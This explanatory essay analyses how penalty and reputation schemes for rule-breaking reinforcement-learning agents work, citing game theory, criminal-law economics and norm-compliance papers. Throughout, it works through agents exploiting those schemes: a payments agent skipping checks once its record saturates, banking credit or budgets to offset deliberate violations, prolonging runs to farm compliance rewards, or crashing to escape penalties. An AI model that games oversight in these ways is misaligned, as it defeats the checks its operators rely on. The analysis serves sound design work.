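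Ebrahimi and Franceschetti model audits that can falsely accuse honest people. They find that more intense auditing raises welfare up to the level that just deters cheating, and lowers it beyond that. In their model, a firm that doesn't bear the harm of false accusations prefers severe penalties and little checking, while a planner who counts that harm prefers milder penalties and more checking. The model has no records, but a longer penalty is a more severe one, so the result suggests improving the monitor before lengthening the penalty.

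### Price wars with no cheats

Economists have long studied punishment under noisy evidence. *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information* (Green and Porter, 1984) models a cartel whose members agree to hold back output to keep the price high. Each firm can see the market price but not how much the others produce, and the price drops if somebody cheats or if demand is weak. If the firms ended the cartel for good at the first low price, weak demand would eventually destroy it.

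The firms agree on a trigger price instead. When the market price falls below it, every firm spends a fixed number of periods producing as much as it would without a cartel, then returns to the agreement. The punishment must be severe enough that a firm gains no more from producing a little extra than it expects to lose by making the punishment more likely.

In the resulting equilibrium nobody cheats, but price wars happen anyway. Each firm knows that weak demand caused the low price, because the others had no reason to cheat. It still joins in the punishment, because cheating would be profitable if the firms didn't punish low prices. Green and Porter give an example where the price falls below the trigger in 2.5% of normal weeks and each price war lasts ten weeks. That makes about one price war a year, so the firms spend a fifth of their time in price wars. The figures are close to Porter's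 estimates for the American rail freight cartel of the 1880s.

A designer who waives the penalty whenever an agent is probably innocent would undo the deterrent in the same way. If agents rarely violate the rule, most flags may well be false, and a waiver based on the agent's good history would excuse the real violations too. But a designer can check the logs, whereas the cartel sees only a price and can't single out a cheat. An appeal that looks for new evidence about the flagged step lowers the false flag rate without much changing the chance of catching an agent that really skipped the step. Designers can also commit to penalties more easily. Qazi notes that when software carries out the penalties automatically, nobody has to wonder whether the punisher will follow through.

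### Waiting for a second offence

Another way to deal with noise is to let the first apparent violation pass. In *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive*, Fudenberg, Rand and Dreber tested how people handle noise by having 384 participants play a repeated prisoner's dilemma in pairs. In each round, a player could cooperate, by paying a cost to give the partner a larger benefit, or defect and pay nothing. After each round, the game continued with probability 7/8. In most sessions, the computer sometimes reversed a player's choice, and the partner saw only the resulting move, not the one the player had intended.

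The researchers separate *leniency*, which means continuing to cooperate after the partner's first defection, from *forgiveness*, which means returning to cooperation after punishing. Both were more common when moves could be mistakes. These are the results when the benefit was four times the cost:

| Share of choices the computer reversed | Lenient responses | Forgiving responses |
|---|---|---|
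| None | 42% | 19% |
| 1 in 16 | 77% | 47% |
| 1 in 8 | 66% | 32% |

Fudenberg and colleagues then estimated which strategies people were using and simulated what each strategy would earn against that mix. The next table shows some of the payoffs with the same benefit and one choice in eight reversed.

| Strategy | Expected payoff |
|---|---|
| Punish for one round after two defections in a row | 29.67 |
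| Punish forever after three rounds in a row with a defection | 29.23 |
| Punish for one round after every defection | 29.01 |
| Punish forever after the first defection | 23.99 |
| Always defect | 21.04 |

Permanent punishment did badly when a single defection triggered it, but it earned almost as much as the best forgiving strategy when it began only after three rounds in a row with a defection. When the benefit of cooperating was only twice the cost, the most successful strategy in use punished permanently, but only after two such rounds in a row. The experiment therefore makes a better case for leniency, meaning waiting before punishing, than for forgiveness. It isn't a strong test of permanence, however, because the games lasted about eight rounds on average.

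Leniency also invites abuse, because an agent that knows its first skip will go unpunished has good reason to take it. A player who defected in the first round and then followed the best strategy in the table would have earned slightly more, 29.73, although nobody seems to have tried it.

The study has held up fairly well. The entry *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive* in FORRT's online atlas of replications lists one attempt to repeat it, which succeeded. There is some dispute about the strategies, though. In *It's Payback Time*, Bigoni, Casari and colleagues reanalyzed the same data and found that a strategy they call Payback explains most of the evidence for tit-for-tat, the strategy of copying the partner's last move.

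Harré (2025), in *From Firms to Computation*, proposes another kind of leniency, a penalty that grows with the number of past defections. In this version of the prisoner's dilemma, defecting always saves a player one year in jail, but the rules add a fixed extra sentence for each defection already in the player's count. If the extra sentence is 0.4 years, defecting no longer reduces a player's jail time once the count reaches three. A player with a count of zero gets no extra sentence, so the scheme spares honest mistakes but doesn't deter a one-off violation. Harré suggests that the count could decay exponentially so that occasional lapses don't increase an agent's penalties forever, but doesn't test the idea.

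A designer who wants permanent penalties could instead demand much stronger evidence before imposing one. *Test-then-Punish* (Capitaine, Scheid and colleagues, 2026) describes how to do this when players agree to choose among actions with certain probabilities. A single action cannot reveal whether a player is keeping to the agreement, so each player runs a statistical test on everything the others have done so far, and starts a permanent punishment only when the evidence of cheating is strong enough.

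One version of the test keeps the probability of ever punishing an innocent player below a chosen limit, even if the game never ends. A 1% limit is far stricter than a 1% false flag rate per step, which makes a false flag almost certain in the long run. But this version only handles a cheat who always deviates in the same way. A second version examines actions in separate batches and handles any pattern of cheating, but it doesn't limit the probability of a false punishment over the whole game.

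A single skipped check hardly moves either version of the test if the evidence for it is weak. Both versions suit rules about how often an agent does something, where the harm comes from a pattern. Waiting for a pattern is too slow when one violation can do serious damage.

### HAVA, a reputation that recovers

Varys, Cerutti and colleagues (2025), in *HAVA*, built a forgiving record into reinforcement learning and tried it at several speeds of forgiveness. Their agent has a reputation $w$ between 0 and 1, which forms part of the state. After each action, the program measures how well the action complied with the norms. The result, $\delta_t$, is 1 for full compliance and falls to 0 once the action is further from the permitted ones than a set tolerance. The reputation then changes as follows:

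$$w_{t+1} = \min\{\,w_t + \alpha\,(e^{w_t}-1) + 0.001,\ \ \delta_t\,\}$$

A serious violation drops the reputation to 0. Good behaviour then raises it at a speed that depends on the forgiveness parameter $\alpha$ (unrelated to the $\alpha$ in the formula for false flags). With $\alpha = 10$, the reputation goes from 0 to 0.001, 0.012, about 0.13 and then 1, so four clean steps restore it. Recovery takes 15 steps with $\alpha = 0.5$ and 45 with $\alpha = 0.1$.

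Recovery in HAVA is slow at first and then speeds up. With $\alpha = 0.1$, the reputation is only about 0.07 after 22 clean steps, nearly halfway through the recovery period. By contrast, a record that loses a tenth of its weight at each step gives the most relief at the start. HAVA's record is therefore closer to a reset than to a fade, because the penalty stays nearly full for most of the period and then lifts quickly at the end.

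The program multiplies the agent's reward for the task by the agent's new reputation, $w_{t+1}$, if the reward is positive, and by $2 - w_{t+1}$ if it is negative.

At a reputation of 0, the agent earns nothing from its successes and its losses double, so the size of the penalty depends on what the agent would otherwise have earned. The payments agent, by contrast, loses a fixed 1 per step. The new reputation also applies to the reward for the violation itself. If skipping a check would immediately earn the agent 5, it earns 0 when the program detects the violation, however quickly the agent regains its reputation. The speed of forgiveness matters when a violation brings its reward later, for example by shortening the route to a goal.

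Varys and colleagues use such a case as their first example. An agent crosses a grid of 49 squares, losing 1 for each move and earning 100 at the goal. Under a social norm, it should keep off nine squares of lawn. The researchers wrote three routes by hand and calculated the discounted return of each. One route broke the norm badly, one broke it less, and one kept off the lawn.

| $\alpha$ | Clean steps to recover | Worst route | Milder route | Clean route |
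|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4 | 86 | 76 | 67 |
| 5 | 5 | 15 | 75 | 67 |
| 4 | 6 | 5 | 75 | 67 |
| 2 | 7 | −5 | 73 | 67 |
| 1.6 | 8 | −7 | 73 | 67 |
| 1.2 | 9 | −8 | 27 | 67 |
| 1 | 10 | −8 | 6 | 67 |

With $\alpha = 10$, the agent on the worst route has regained its full reputation when it reaches the goal, so it collects all 100. With $\alpha = 5$, its reputation is only 0.26 on arrival, so it collects 26. One extra step of recovery cuts the return from 86 to 15. The milder route remains the best choice until recovery takes nine steps. A penalty like this one has to last until the agent collects the reward from its violation. The formulas at the start of this section don't capture this because they assume the same loss at every step.

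In the second test, the agent drove a simulated car across a busy junction from west to east. It had to give way to a vehicle from the north, and it earned more for going faster. Fixed rules set the speed limit, the right of way and safe speeds. If the agent chose a speed that broke these rules, the simulator replaced it with the closest safe one, and the attempt counted against the agent's reputation. The social norms covered how sharply drivers speed up and slow down, which a model learned from simulated human drives. The agent could break these norms, but doing so also counted against its reputation. The tolerance was 1 km/h.

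The crossing took about 220 actions, and the agents trained for about 35,000 crossings. The human drives ended between steps 217 and 225. Agents with recovery times of 4 and 15 steps finished at about step 200, too fast to pass for human. Agents with a recovery time of 45 steps, about a fifth of the drive, finished at step 225 on average, and their speeds did not differ significantly from the human ones (p = 0.42).

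Varys and colleagues also trained agents with only one kind of norm. Agents with only the fixed rules finished at about step 150 and accelerated aggressively. Agents with only the learned norms, and no simulator to stop them, finished at about step 160 and drove through the junction without giving way. Both groups had the same slow forgiveness available, so a long penalty did not make up for the missing rules.

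Varys and colleagues suggest lowering $\alpha$ only until the compliant policy becomes the best one. They note that lowering it further does no harm, since the clean route earns 67 at every setting. Those earnings stay constant only because the program never flags the clean route by mistake. With false flags at 1% of steps and a recovery time of 45 steps, an innocent agent would have less than its full reputation about 36% of the time. In the traffic test, a learned model judged whether the agent followed social norms. Such a model can be wrong, and the experiments didn't measure how often it was or what effect its errors had.

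The experiments also leave out violations that nobody detects, agents that can't see their own reputation, and any comparison with a permanent record. HAVA has no permanent setting, because even with $\alpha = 0$ the constant 0.001 restores a reputation in 1,000 clean steps. The traffic results cover three recovery speeds in one task, and only the slowest worked. An even slower recovery might have worked as well or better.

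## Keeping an incentive to behave after a violation

The calculations in the previous section assume that the agent breaks the rule once and then complies. A penalty that deters this agent can have no deterrent effect on one that plans to keep breaking the rule.

Under a permanent flag, one skip gains the payments agent 5 and loses it 19. Its record can't get any worse after that, so an agent that skips at every step still loses only 19. Its gains of 5 per step are worth 100 today, which leaves it 81 ahead. Five skips in a row are enough for a profit.

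A six-step flag fails in the same way if each new skip only restarts the six steps. An agent that never stops skipping loses 1 at every step after the first, as it would with a permanent flag, and nets the same 81. Even an agent that skips only twice in a row comes out ahead, gaining 9.75 and losing 5.73, because the second skip lengthens the penalty by only one step.

After the first violation, the agent's incentive depends on the *marginal penalty*, the extra loss that one more violation causes, given the record the agent already has. Let $D(u)$ be the discounted penalties still ahead of an agent that has record $u$ and complies from now on. The marginal penalty is then

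$$M(u) = \gamma\,\big[D(u_{\text{skip}}) - D(u_{\text{check}})\big]$$

where $u_{\text{skip}}$ and $u_{\text{check}}$ are the records the agent would take into the next step after a skip and after a check. If $M(u)$ is at least as large as the gain $g$ for every possible record, the agent can't do better than comply, whatever it has done before. If $M(u)$ is smaller than $g$ for some record, an agent with that record gains by skipping. (This is a standard result in dynamic programming: a policy is optimal if no single departure from it pays.) The previous section's formulas give $M$ only for a clean record.

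For the six-step flag with a restarting clock, the marginal penalty depends on how close the agent is to clearing its record.

| Clean steps still needed | Marginal penalty of a skip |
|---|---|
| 0 (clean) | 5.03 |
| 1 | 5.03 |
| 2 | 4.08 |
| 3 | 3.18 |
| 4 | 2.32 |
| 5 | 1.51 |
| 6 | 0.74 |

Right after a skip, an agent loses 0.74 and gains 5 by skipping again. A record this bad is *saturated*, meaning a further violation adds little or no loss.

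A larger penalty doesn't restore the incentive to comply once a record is saturated. If the permanent flag took away 6 per step instead of 1, an agent that skipped every check would gain 100 and lose 114, so an agent with a clean record would comply. But once flagged, an agent loses 6 per step whatever it does, and each skip still gains it 5. One false positive would therefore lead an honest agent to skip every check from then on.

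### Penalties that add up

The designer can avoid saturation by giving each violation its own penalty. For example, if every skip starts its own six-step penalty and the penalties run side by side, an agent with three recent skips loses 3 per step. Each skip then adds a discounted penalty of 5.03, regardless of how many came before it. Fading penalties also avoid saturation if they add up. If they keep 90% of their weight at each step, each skip adds a discounted penalty of 6.55.

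The next table compares these designs with several that saturate. The last column gives the discounted total for an agent that skips at every step.

| Record | First skip costs | Second in a row costs | Tenth in a row costs | Net result of always skipping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permanent flag | 19 | 0 | 0 | +81 |
| Six-step flag, clock restarts | 5.03 | 0.74 | 0.74 | +81 |
| Six-step penalties, one after another | 5.03 | 4.43 | 0.38 | +81 |
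| Permanent count, capped at three | 19 | 19 | 0 | +46 |
| Six-step penalties, side by side | 5.03 | 5.03 | 5.03 | −0.7 |
| Six-step penalties, side by side, loss capped at 3 per step | 5.03 | 5.03 | 2.32 | +46 |
| Fading penalties that add up | 6.55 | 6.55 | 6.55 | −31 |

The counter from the section on reward machines makes penalties run one after another. Each skip adds six clean steps to what the agent owes, so ten skips mean sixty steps of punishment. This is less strict than it looks, because the agent never loses more than 1 at any step, and the later penalties are so far ahead that discounting reduces them to almost nothing.

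With the loss capped at 3 per step, the side-by-side design no longer deters violations. The agent gains 5 from each skip and loses nothing on the first, 1 on the second, 2 on the third and 3 on each later one, for a net result of 46. The fading record has the same net result under this cap. In general, a cap at or below the gain from a violation can't deter a run of violations, because no step leaves the agent with a net loss.

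It is easy to introduce a cap by accident. A finite reward machine needs one if it counts violations that never expire, and any trust score with a minimum value has one built in. Penalties that remove permissions are also capped, because an agent that has lost all its tools can't be penalized further this way. Side-by-side penalties with an expiry date don't need an artificial cap. The payments agent can have at most six running at once, so 64 memory states are enough to track them. The fading record also has a natural upper limit. Some reputation scores penalize each new violation more heavily than the last, as the next section describes.

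The designer can also remove the gain from a violation. In HAVA, an agent's reputation stops falling at 0 and its clock restarts, but a serious violation that the program detects earns no immediate reward, however many came before it.

### Rules the agent can no longer satisfy

Some researchers write an agent's rules in temporal logic, a formal language for statements such as "always check before paying", and use software to turn each formula into an automaton that issues rewards. This can create a permanent record of violations even if nobody chose to have one.

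In *Expressive Temporal Specifications for Reward Monitoring*, Adalat and Belardinelli (2025) describe an automaton that gives a fixed reward, zero or negative, when the agent breaks a safety rule and at every later step of the run. They want to prevent an agent from returning to a positive total after an unsafe act, and give the example of a self-driving car that runs a red light.

Clamping works differently from a permanent flag if it covers the agent's whole reward. Suppose the clamped reward is −1. The payments agent then loses 20 by skipping and gets none of the gain, from this skip or any later one, so a long run of skips is no more tempting than a single skip. But checking no longer earns it anything either, because every policy now receives −1 per step, and the learning algorithm has no basis for preferring one to another. The agent may keep checking because it learned to while its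 record was clean, or it may do something else. A negative clamp also gives the agent a reason to end the run early if it can, for example by crashing a car it is driving, because the penalties then stop.

A clamp at zero deters an agent only if honest work earns it more than zero. The payments agent earns 0 for honest work, so it would be indifferent between doing the checks and skipping them. If the clamp covers only the part of the reward that concerns the broken rule, and the agent still earns rewards for the task, the clamp has the same effect as the permanent flag, and the agent should skip every check.

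*Cautious Reinforcement Learning with Logical Constraints* (Hasanbeig, Abate and Kroening, 2020) describes the same point of no return in terms of the automaton. A *non-accepting sink component* is a set of automaton states from which no policy can still satisfy the formula. If the formula is "always check before paying", skipping one check puts the agent in a sink. The system gives a positive reward for progress toward satisfying the formula and zero otherwise, so an agent in a sink gets zero whatever it does. The paper uses sinks to prevent violations, since an agent that knows where they are can predict which events would lead into one, but this doesn't help an agent that is already in a sink.

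Grading the violations helps a little, because the agent keeps an incentive to avoid worse violations, though not to avoid repeating the same one. Adalat and Belardinelli's automata can score compliance anywhere between 0 and 1, and for an "always" rule they keep the lowest score so far. Without the clamp, a car whose score once dropped to 0.4 for following too closely could follow at that distance again without lowering its score, which would fall further only if the car got closer.

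### Duties that begin with a violation

If an agent sends a payment without checking the account, it can still check straight afterwards, perhaps in time to recall the money. The duty to do so is a *contrary-to-duty obligation*, a duty that applies because the agent has broken another one.

Duties that arise after a violation don't fit a logic that sorts situations only into perfect and imperfect. *Modeling Contrary-to-Duty with CP-nets* (2020) explains that in standard deontic logic, the usual formal logic of obligation, something is obligatory if and only if it holds in every perfect world. No perfect world contains an unchecked payment, so the logic has no good way to describe what the agent should do after one. It would need to rank at least three situations, from best to worst: the agent checks on time, it skips the check but does it late, or it never checks.

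Separate penalties can produce this ranking. Suppose the effort of a late check lowers the payments agent's reward by 2. The designer subtracts 6 for each skip and another 3 if no late check follows. Ignoring discounting, an agent that checks on time gets 0, one that skips and checks late gets 5 − 6 − 2 = −3, and one that skips and does nothing gets 5 − 6 − 3 = −4. A single penalty of 9 for skipping would deter the skip more strongly, but an agent that had skipped anyway would have no reason to run the late check.

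Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan (2024), in *Norm Compliance in Reinforcement Learning Agents via Restraining Bolts*, built this into reinforcement learning. A *restraining bolt* is a list of temporal logic formulas, each with a reward for satisfying it. Their *normative* restraining bolt instead lists formulas that describe violations, each with a penalty.

They tested it on a simulated merchant who gathers wood and ore and carries them to a market. Bandits attack in certain areas, and the merchant can fight, hand over its goods or make a hopeless attempt to escape. One rule forbids entering a dangerous area, with a penalty of 5. A contrary-to-duty rule requires a merchant under attack to hand over its goods, with a penalty of 120 for refusing. The trained merchant had to cross one dangerous area to reach the market, and it handed over its goods there. It then stayed out of a second dangerous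 area, which it could have entered for more resources.

The merchant's second choice depended on resetting the automaton. The formula for the first violation is roughly "at some point the merchant is in a dangerous area". Once this is true, it stays true for the rest of the run, so the automaton would keep issuing the penalty at every step. Neufeld and colleagues therefore return the automaton to its starting state after each violation of this kind. They note that without the reset, the merchant would have entered the second area too, since it would be punished either way. If a rule requires the agent to maintain some condition until a deadline, the automaton goes back only one state, because the duty is still in force.

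This design keeps no lasting record of a violation. It penalizes the agent once for each violation, so each further violation still carries the full penalty. However, the demonstration used only one map, and the researchers found the penalties by trial and error.

In a follow-up, *Combining MORL with Restraining Bolts to Learn Normative Behaviour* (2025), the same three researchers compute the smallest penalties that work. For the merchant these are 2.9 for entering a dangerous area and 67.7 for refusing to hand over the goods, roughly half the hand-picked values. They also prove that a policy that is optimal for every rule at once minimizes the discounted number of violations of each. No such policy exists if obeying one rule means breaking another, so the designer has to rank the rules. The computation is slow, taking about two and a half hours for one pair of conflicting rules on this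 small map.

*Scalable Learning of Challenging Normative Behaviours with Deep RL* (Neufeld, Engesser and Tappler, 2026) trains neural networks to play the arcade game Pac-Man under a set of rules. In the hardest test, one rule forbids eating ghosts and another requires the agent to eat one before it scores 100 points, so some violation is unavoidable. A contrary-to-duty rule then requires the agent to stand still for a turn after eating a ghost. Agents trained without rules ate about 3.6 ghosts per game, while those trained with the rules ate 0.86 or 1.10, depending on the learning algorithm. Breaking a rule once didn't lead these agents to abandon it. One group always stood still after eating a ghost, and the other failed to do so about three times in a thousand games. The results cover 20 separately trained agents for each algorithm and 10,000 games per agent. These agents received a list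 of game features as input. When agents had to learn from screen images instead, training on conflicting rules failed because the penalty for not eating a ghost came too long after the choices that caused it.

A supervisor can also limit an agent's misbehavior after a violation without relying on penalties. *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance* (Neufeld, 2022) describes a supervisor that removes forbidden actions from the agent's options. If every option breaks some rule, the supervisor scores each one by how much of the rule set it violates and recommends the one that violates the least.

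Designers who rely on penalties can check whether an agent still has an incentive to comply after a violation. *Formal Ethical Obligations in Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Shea-Blymyer and Abbas, 2024) presents an algorithm that works out what every optimal policy guarantees from a given point on, for models with tens of thousands of states. Its example is a drone that carries biohazardous material and should avoid a playground with at least a given probability. Running the algorithm from a point just after a violation would show whether the rewards still favour compliance.

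### A way back or a quick end

If a flag clears after a number of clean steps, the loss per step has to be much larger than in the one-off calculation. The agent is hardest to deter right after a skip, because another skip then adds only one step of loss, at the far end of the penalty. The table shows the loss per step needed to deter the payments agent, assuming that the designer catches every skip.

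| Clean steps to clear the record | Loss per step that deters a single skip from a clean record | Loss per step that deters a skip from any record |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.26 | 5.26 |
| 3 | 1.85 | 5.83 |
| 6 | 0.99 | 6.80 |
| 20 | 0.41 | 13.9 |
| 50 | 0.29 | 65 |
| Never clears | 0.26 | No loss is enough |

A longer penalty makes the first skip less attractive, but it also delays the reward for good behaviour, so an agent with a bad record has less reason to try. This is the theory's best argument against a permanent flag. It doesn't apply to penalties that add up, where the value in the middle column of the table is enough for any record.

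A flag that expires at a fixed time regardless of conduct is even worse if violations in the meantime don't count, because the agent then faces no added penalty for committing more of them before the flag expires.

Rewarding an agent for complying gives it something to earn even after a violation, but it can also give the agent a reason to delay. Neufeld and colleagues show this in their 2024 paper, which puts the merchant on a small map with a rule against cutting wood and a reward for every step without a violation. The reward had to exceed 103 to make obedience worthwhile. But above 60, the merchant did better to stay among the bandits and fail to escape as many times as possible, since each failed attempt was another step of compliance. At the discount factor they used, 0.9, no reward could make obedience worthwhile without also encouraging this delay. Penalties for violations don't create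 this incentive to delay.

Ending the run after a violation prevents later ones, but its deterrent effect, like that of a clamp at zero, depends on what the agent would otherwise have earned. If the payments agent earned nothing for honest work, it would take the 5 and stop. Losing the income from honest work outweighs the gain from one skip only if that work earns more than about 0.26 per step. Some training set-ups weaken the deterrent further with a small penalty for every step. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas's drone, for example, loses 1 at each location until it reaches the hospital. If the remaining penalties on a trip add up to more than the reward for arriving, such an agent does better by committing a violation that ends the run than by finishing the trip.

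In deployment, ending the run means shutting the agent down or revoking its access. This suits violations so serious that the operator wouldn't want the agent to keep working. Ending the run over skipped checks would lose a lot of useful work, because if 1% of steps were falsely flagged, an honest agent would last only 100 steps on average.

### As well hang for a sheep as for a lamb

Saturated penalties are also a problem in criminal law. Stigler (1974), in *The Optimum Enforcement of Laws*, argues that severe punishment for small crimes can remove the deterrent to large ones. If the law executes people for both minor assault and murder, the penalty gives someone who has decided on an assault no reason to stop short of murder. Similarly, a thief who would lose a hand for taking $5 risks no greater punishment by taking $5,000. Stigler adds that convicting innocent people also weakens deterrence,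 as false flags do for the payments agent.

Suppose a payments agent has been flagged for skipping a check, and further violations would add nothing to its record. It has no reason to avoid skipping another check, and if the flag is the only penalty, it also has no reason to avoid something worse, such as paying an unapproved account. If an agent can lose only so much, the designer has to keep some of that loss in reserve for later or worse violations. Mookherjee and Png (1994), in *Marginal Deterrence in Enforcement of Law*, reach a similar conclusion with a model in which people choose how harmful an act to commit. In their model, the expected penalty for less harmful acts should rise by less than the harm does, and some very minor acts should be legal.

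California tested the idea on a large scale with its three-strikes law of 1994. It doubled the sentence for a second strike and imposed three times the normal sentence or 25 years to life, whichever was longer, for a third. Any felony could be the third strike, so a person with two strikes faced much the same sentence for a theft as for a robbery.

Iyengar (2008), in *I'd rather be Hanged for a Sheep than a Lamb*, studied people arrested in Los Angeles, San Francisco and San Diego between 1990 and 1999. People with two strikes differ from people with one in other ways, so Iyengar compared people who had committed the same crimes in a different order, before and after the three-strikes law. The order mattered because only certain crimes, such as burglary, counted as a first strike, after which any felony added another. Someone who had committed a burglary and then a theft faced a third strike,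 while someone who had committed the theft first faced only a second.

| Effect of the law | Facing a second strike | Facing a third strike |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of reoffending within two years | Down 9 percentage points | Down 14 percentage points |
| Chance that a new crime was violent | Up 4 percentage points | Up about 9 percentage points |
| Chance that a new crime was outside California | Up 6 percentage points | Up 8.5 percentage points |

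The law deterred many people from reoffending, but those who did reoffend were more likely to choose a violent crime. Robbery and rape became a larger share of new crimes, while burglary and theft became a smaller one. Murder's share also fell, which fits the theory because premeditated murder could still bring the death penalty.

The shift toward violence may also have occurred because the law mostly deterred non-violent offenders, which would leave violent crimes as a larger share of the total even if nobody had switched. Iyengar acknowledges that the data can't fully separate the two explanations. Some evidence points to switching, such as an increase in the share of rapes and assaults that came with a charge of theft or a similar crime. Even if switching explains the whole shift, Iyengar estimates that the law prevented more violent crimes than it caused, preventing 74,000 a year through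 lower reoffending and adding 21,000 through greater severity. Other researchers disagree about whether the law deterred crime at all. Iyengar cites several studies that found little effect on overall crime rates, one of which also found an increase in murders.

People facing a third strike in California risked decades in prison for their next crime, and they committed fewer crimes. The law had removed only the extra penalty for a *worse* crime. The payments agent with a permanent flag has lost both the incentive to avoid another violation and the incentive to avoid a worse one, so the Californian evidence gives no reason to expect it to commit fewer violations.

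### Giving up after a lapse

People sometimes abandon a rule after one lapse, even when each further violation still harms them. Psychologists call this the "what-the-hell effect", and the classic evidence comes from dieting. Herman and Mack, in *Restrained and Unrestrained Eating* (1975), gave students milkshakes and then let them eat as much ice cream as they liked. Students who normally restricted their eating ate more ice cream after the milkshakes, apparently because the milkshakes had already ruined the day's diet, while other students ate less. The evidence is weaker outside the laboratory. Tomiyama and colleagues, in *Consumption After a Diet Violation* (2009), tracked what people ate in daily life and found that restrained eaters didn't overeat after breaking their diets.

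An agent that maximizes reward has no reason to give up in this way, because a clean record is worth only the reward that comes with it and a lapse causes no disappointment. But language models learn from human writing, so they might imitate this human pattern. A later section covers how models behave after they have misbehaved.

Stigler's argument applies to AI agents much better because it depends only on gains and losses. It may even fit a trained agent more closely than a person, since many offenders don't know exactly what sentence they face, while a learning algorithm can try the same violation thousands of times and record the results. Iyengar's finding about other states also has a parallel in agents that escape a bad record by changing identity.

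An agent that rarely breaks the rule in training gets little practice at acting with a bad record, so it may behave poorly after a violation even when the penalties are right. One solution is to use the counterfactual experiences described earlier, which let an algorithm learn from records the agent doesn't have. Another is to start some training runs with the record already bad.

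## Giving credit for good behaviour

In the designs described so far, good behaviour at most clears a bad record. A designer can also let an agent build up credit, so that one slip doesn't outweigh a long clean history. But the agent can also use that credit to offset deliberate violations.

Suppose the payments agent has a score that starts at zero, gains 1 point for each check and loses 10 for each skipped check. The penalty for a negative score is so large that the agent never lets the score fall below zero. Ten checks then offset one skip, so over 1,000 steps the agent can skip 90 checks without incurring that penalty, even all in a row at the end. This is *banking*, which means building up credit through good behaviour and using it to offset violations. If each skip took away 100 points, the agent could still skip nine checks.

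Any score that rises with good behaviour and falls with violations determines how much good behaviour makes up for a violation. In Microsoft's draft for networks of agents, the trust score starts at 500 and each new signal has a weight of 0.1. If a clean signal counts as 1,000 and a violation as 0, an agent with a perfect score can commit six violations in a row and still have 531, more than a newcomer. An agent that alternates between clean signals and violations hovers around 500.

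These violations go unpunished only because the agent's treatment depends on a threshold. If every lost point worsens the agent's treatment, each skip still carries a penalty, and the calculations in the previous section apply. But permissions often work by thresholds, since an agent is either allowed to use a tool or not.

### Safety budgets

A safety budget is credit that the designer grants in advance. In constrained reinforcement learning, unsafe steps have a cost, and the agent maximizes its reward while keeping the total cost within the budget. Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues (2022), in *Effects of Safety State Augmentation on Safe Exploration*, add the remaining budget $z$ to the agent's state. It starts at the full budget, and after a step with cost $l_t$ it becomes

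$$z_{t+1} = \frac{z_t - l_t}{\gamma_l}$$

where $\gamma_l$ is a discount factor for costs. If $\gamma_l$ is 1, this is plain subtraction.

The best action often depends on $z$. Sootla and colleagues give the example of a robot with two routes to its goal, which cross partway through a hazardous area. Either route stays within the budget, but a robot that switches routes at the crossing can exceed it, so it needs to know how much of the budget it has already used when it gets there.

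An agent that knows its remaining violation budget can plan when to use it. Suppose the payments agent may skip three checks in 20 steps. Unused skips are worthless at the end, so the best policy uses all three. If every skip gains 5, the agent uses them in the first three steps, because later gains count for less. If some skips gain more than others, it waits for good ones and becomes less selective as the end approaches. If it still has three skips with three steps left, it skips every remaining check.

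Discounting the costs makes this worse, because the unused budget then grows. With $\gamma_l$ at 0.95, a budget of one skip doubles after 14 clean steps. After 59 clean steps it exceeds 20, which is enough to skip every check from then on. The discounted total stays within the original budget because late violations count for less. A designer who wants to limit the actual number of violations should leave costs undiscounted.

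The budget can apply to every run or only on average, and Sootla and colleagues consider both. An average of three skips per run allows six skips in half the runs if there are none in the others, so clean runs offset bad ones.

The paper itself uses the budget to make training safer. It starts with a strict budget and gradually raises it toward the real one, because training with lower budgets usually produced smaller bursts of unsafe behaviour.

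*Beyond Hard Constraints* (Brahmanage and Kumar, 2026) uses the agent's remaining budget to rule out actions. For each state and action, its program estimates the least budget the agent would need from then on. The agent may take the action only if it has that much left. For example, a drone with enough budget for one risky step can't enter a route that needs two.

Subtracting each cost from the budget is enough to enforce the limit only when costs don't depend on chance. Suppose a route costs either 0 or 2, with both equally likely. Its average cost of 1 fits a budget of 1, but after an unlucky trip the agent has overspent and no action is allowed. For such cases, Brahmanage and Kumar track a different quantity that still enforces the limit on average cost. Their method matched or beat earlier ones on standard tests and in a navigation task based on ship traffic in the Singapore Strait.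 It prevents overspending but still lets an agent use its whole budget.

A limit on each step is one possible solution. *From Cumulative Constraints to Adaptive Runtime Safety Control for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (Tomashevskiy, 2026) divides the remaining budget by the number of remaining steps and blocks any action that would use more than that amount. The limit also tightens in dense or changing traffic. In four simulated driving tasks, this method reduced the average collision rate from 0.0822 to 0.0069. The baseline was the same driving policy with no blocking, so the result doesn't show how much the budget itself contributed.

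This limit stops an agent from using its whole budget early, but any unused budget loosens the limit later. Suppose the payments agent has a budget of ten skipped checks over 100 steps, and each skip counts as 1. The limit starts at 0.1, so the system blocks every skip. After 90 steps without a skip, the limit reaches 1, and the agent can skip all ten remaining checks. The driving tasks measured violations by degree, based on how close the car was to other vehicles, which suits this method better than a violation that either happens or doesn't.

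Budgets make sense for rules that an agent may occasionally break, such as a limit on time spent in a risky area. For other rules the budget should be zero, which also makes unsafe actions easier to identify. *Learning to Act Safely with Limited Exposure and Almost Sure Certainty* (Castellano, Min and colleagues, 2021) studies a learner that chooses among machines, some of which can cause damage. If the learner tolerates no damage, it drops a machine the first time it causes damage. It eventually finds every unsafe machine and never drops a safe one. A machine that causes damage one time in ten is dropped after ten tries on average. If some rate of damage is acceptable, the learner needs to see repeated damage and run a statistical test, and it may drop safe machines by mistake.

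### Rewards for doing nothing

The previous section described a simulated merchant that did better by staying among bandits than by finishing its task, because it earned a reward for every step without a violation. It earned this reward even when a rule didn't apply, because a conditional rule such as "if you are at a tree, don't cut wood" is satisfied whenever the merchant isn't at a tree. In their experiments, Neufeld and colleagues saw agents prolong their runs to collect more of this reward and get stuck in cycles.

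On the merchant's map, finishing the task takes ten steps and staying among the bandits takes fifteen. At a discount factor of 0.9, the five extra steps are worth 1.43 times the reward per step. By staying, the merchant gives up a task worth 75 and takes damage worth another 10, so staying is the better choice once the reward exceeds about 60. Robohub's *#IJCAI2025 distinguished paper* (2025), the researchers' explanation of their work for a general audience, gives a more familiar example. If a car earns a reward for obeying "if pedestrians are at the crossing, stop", it also earns the reward on an empty road, so it may learn to delay reaching its destination.

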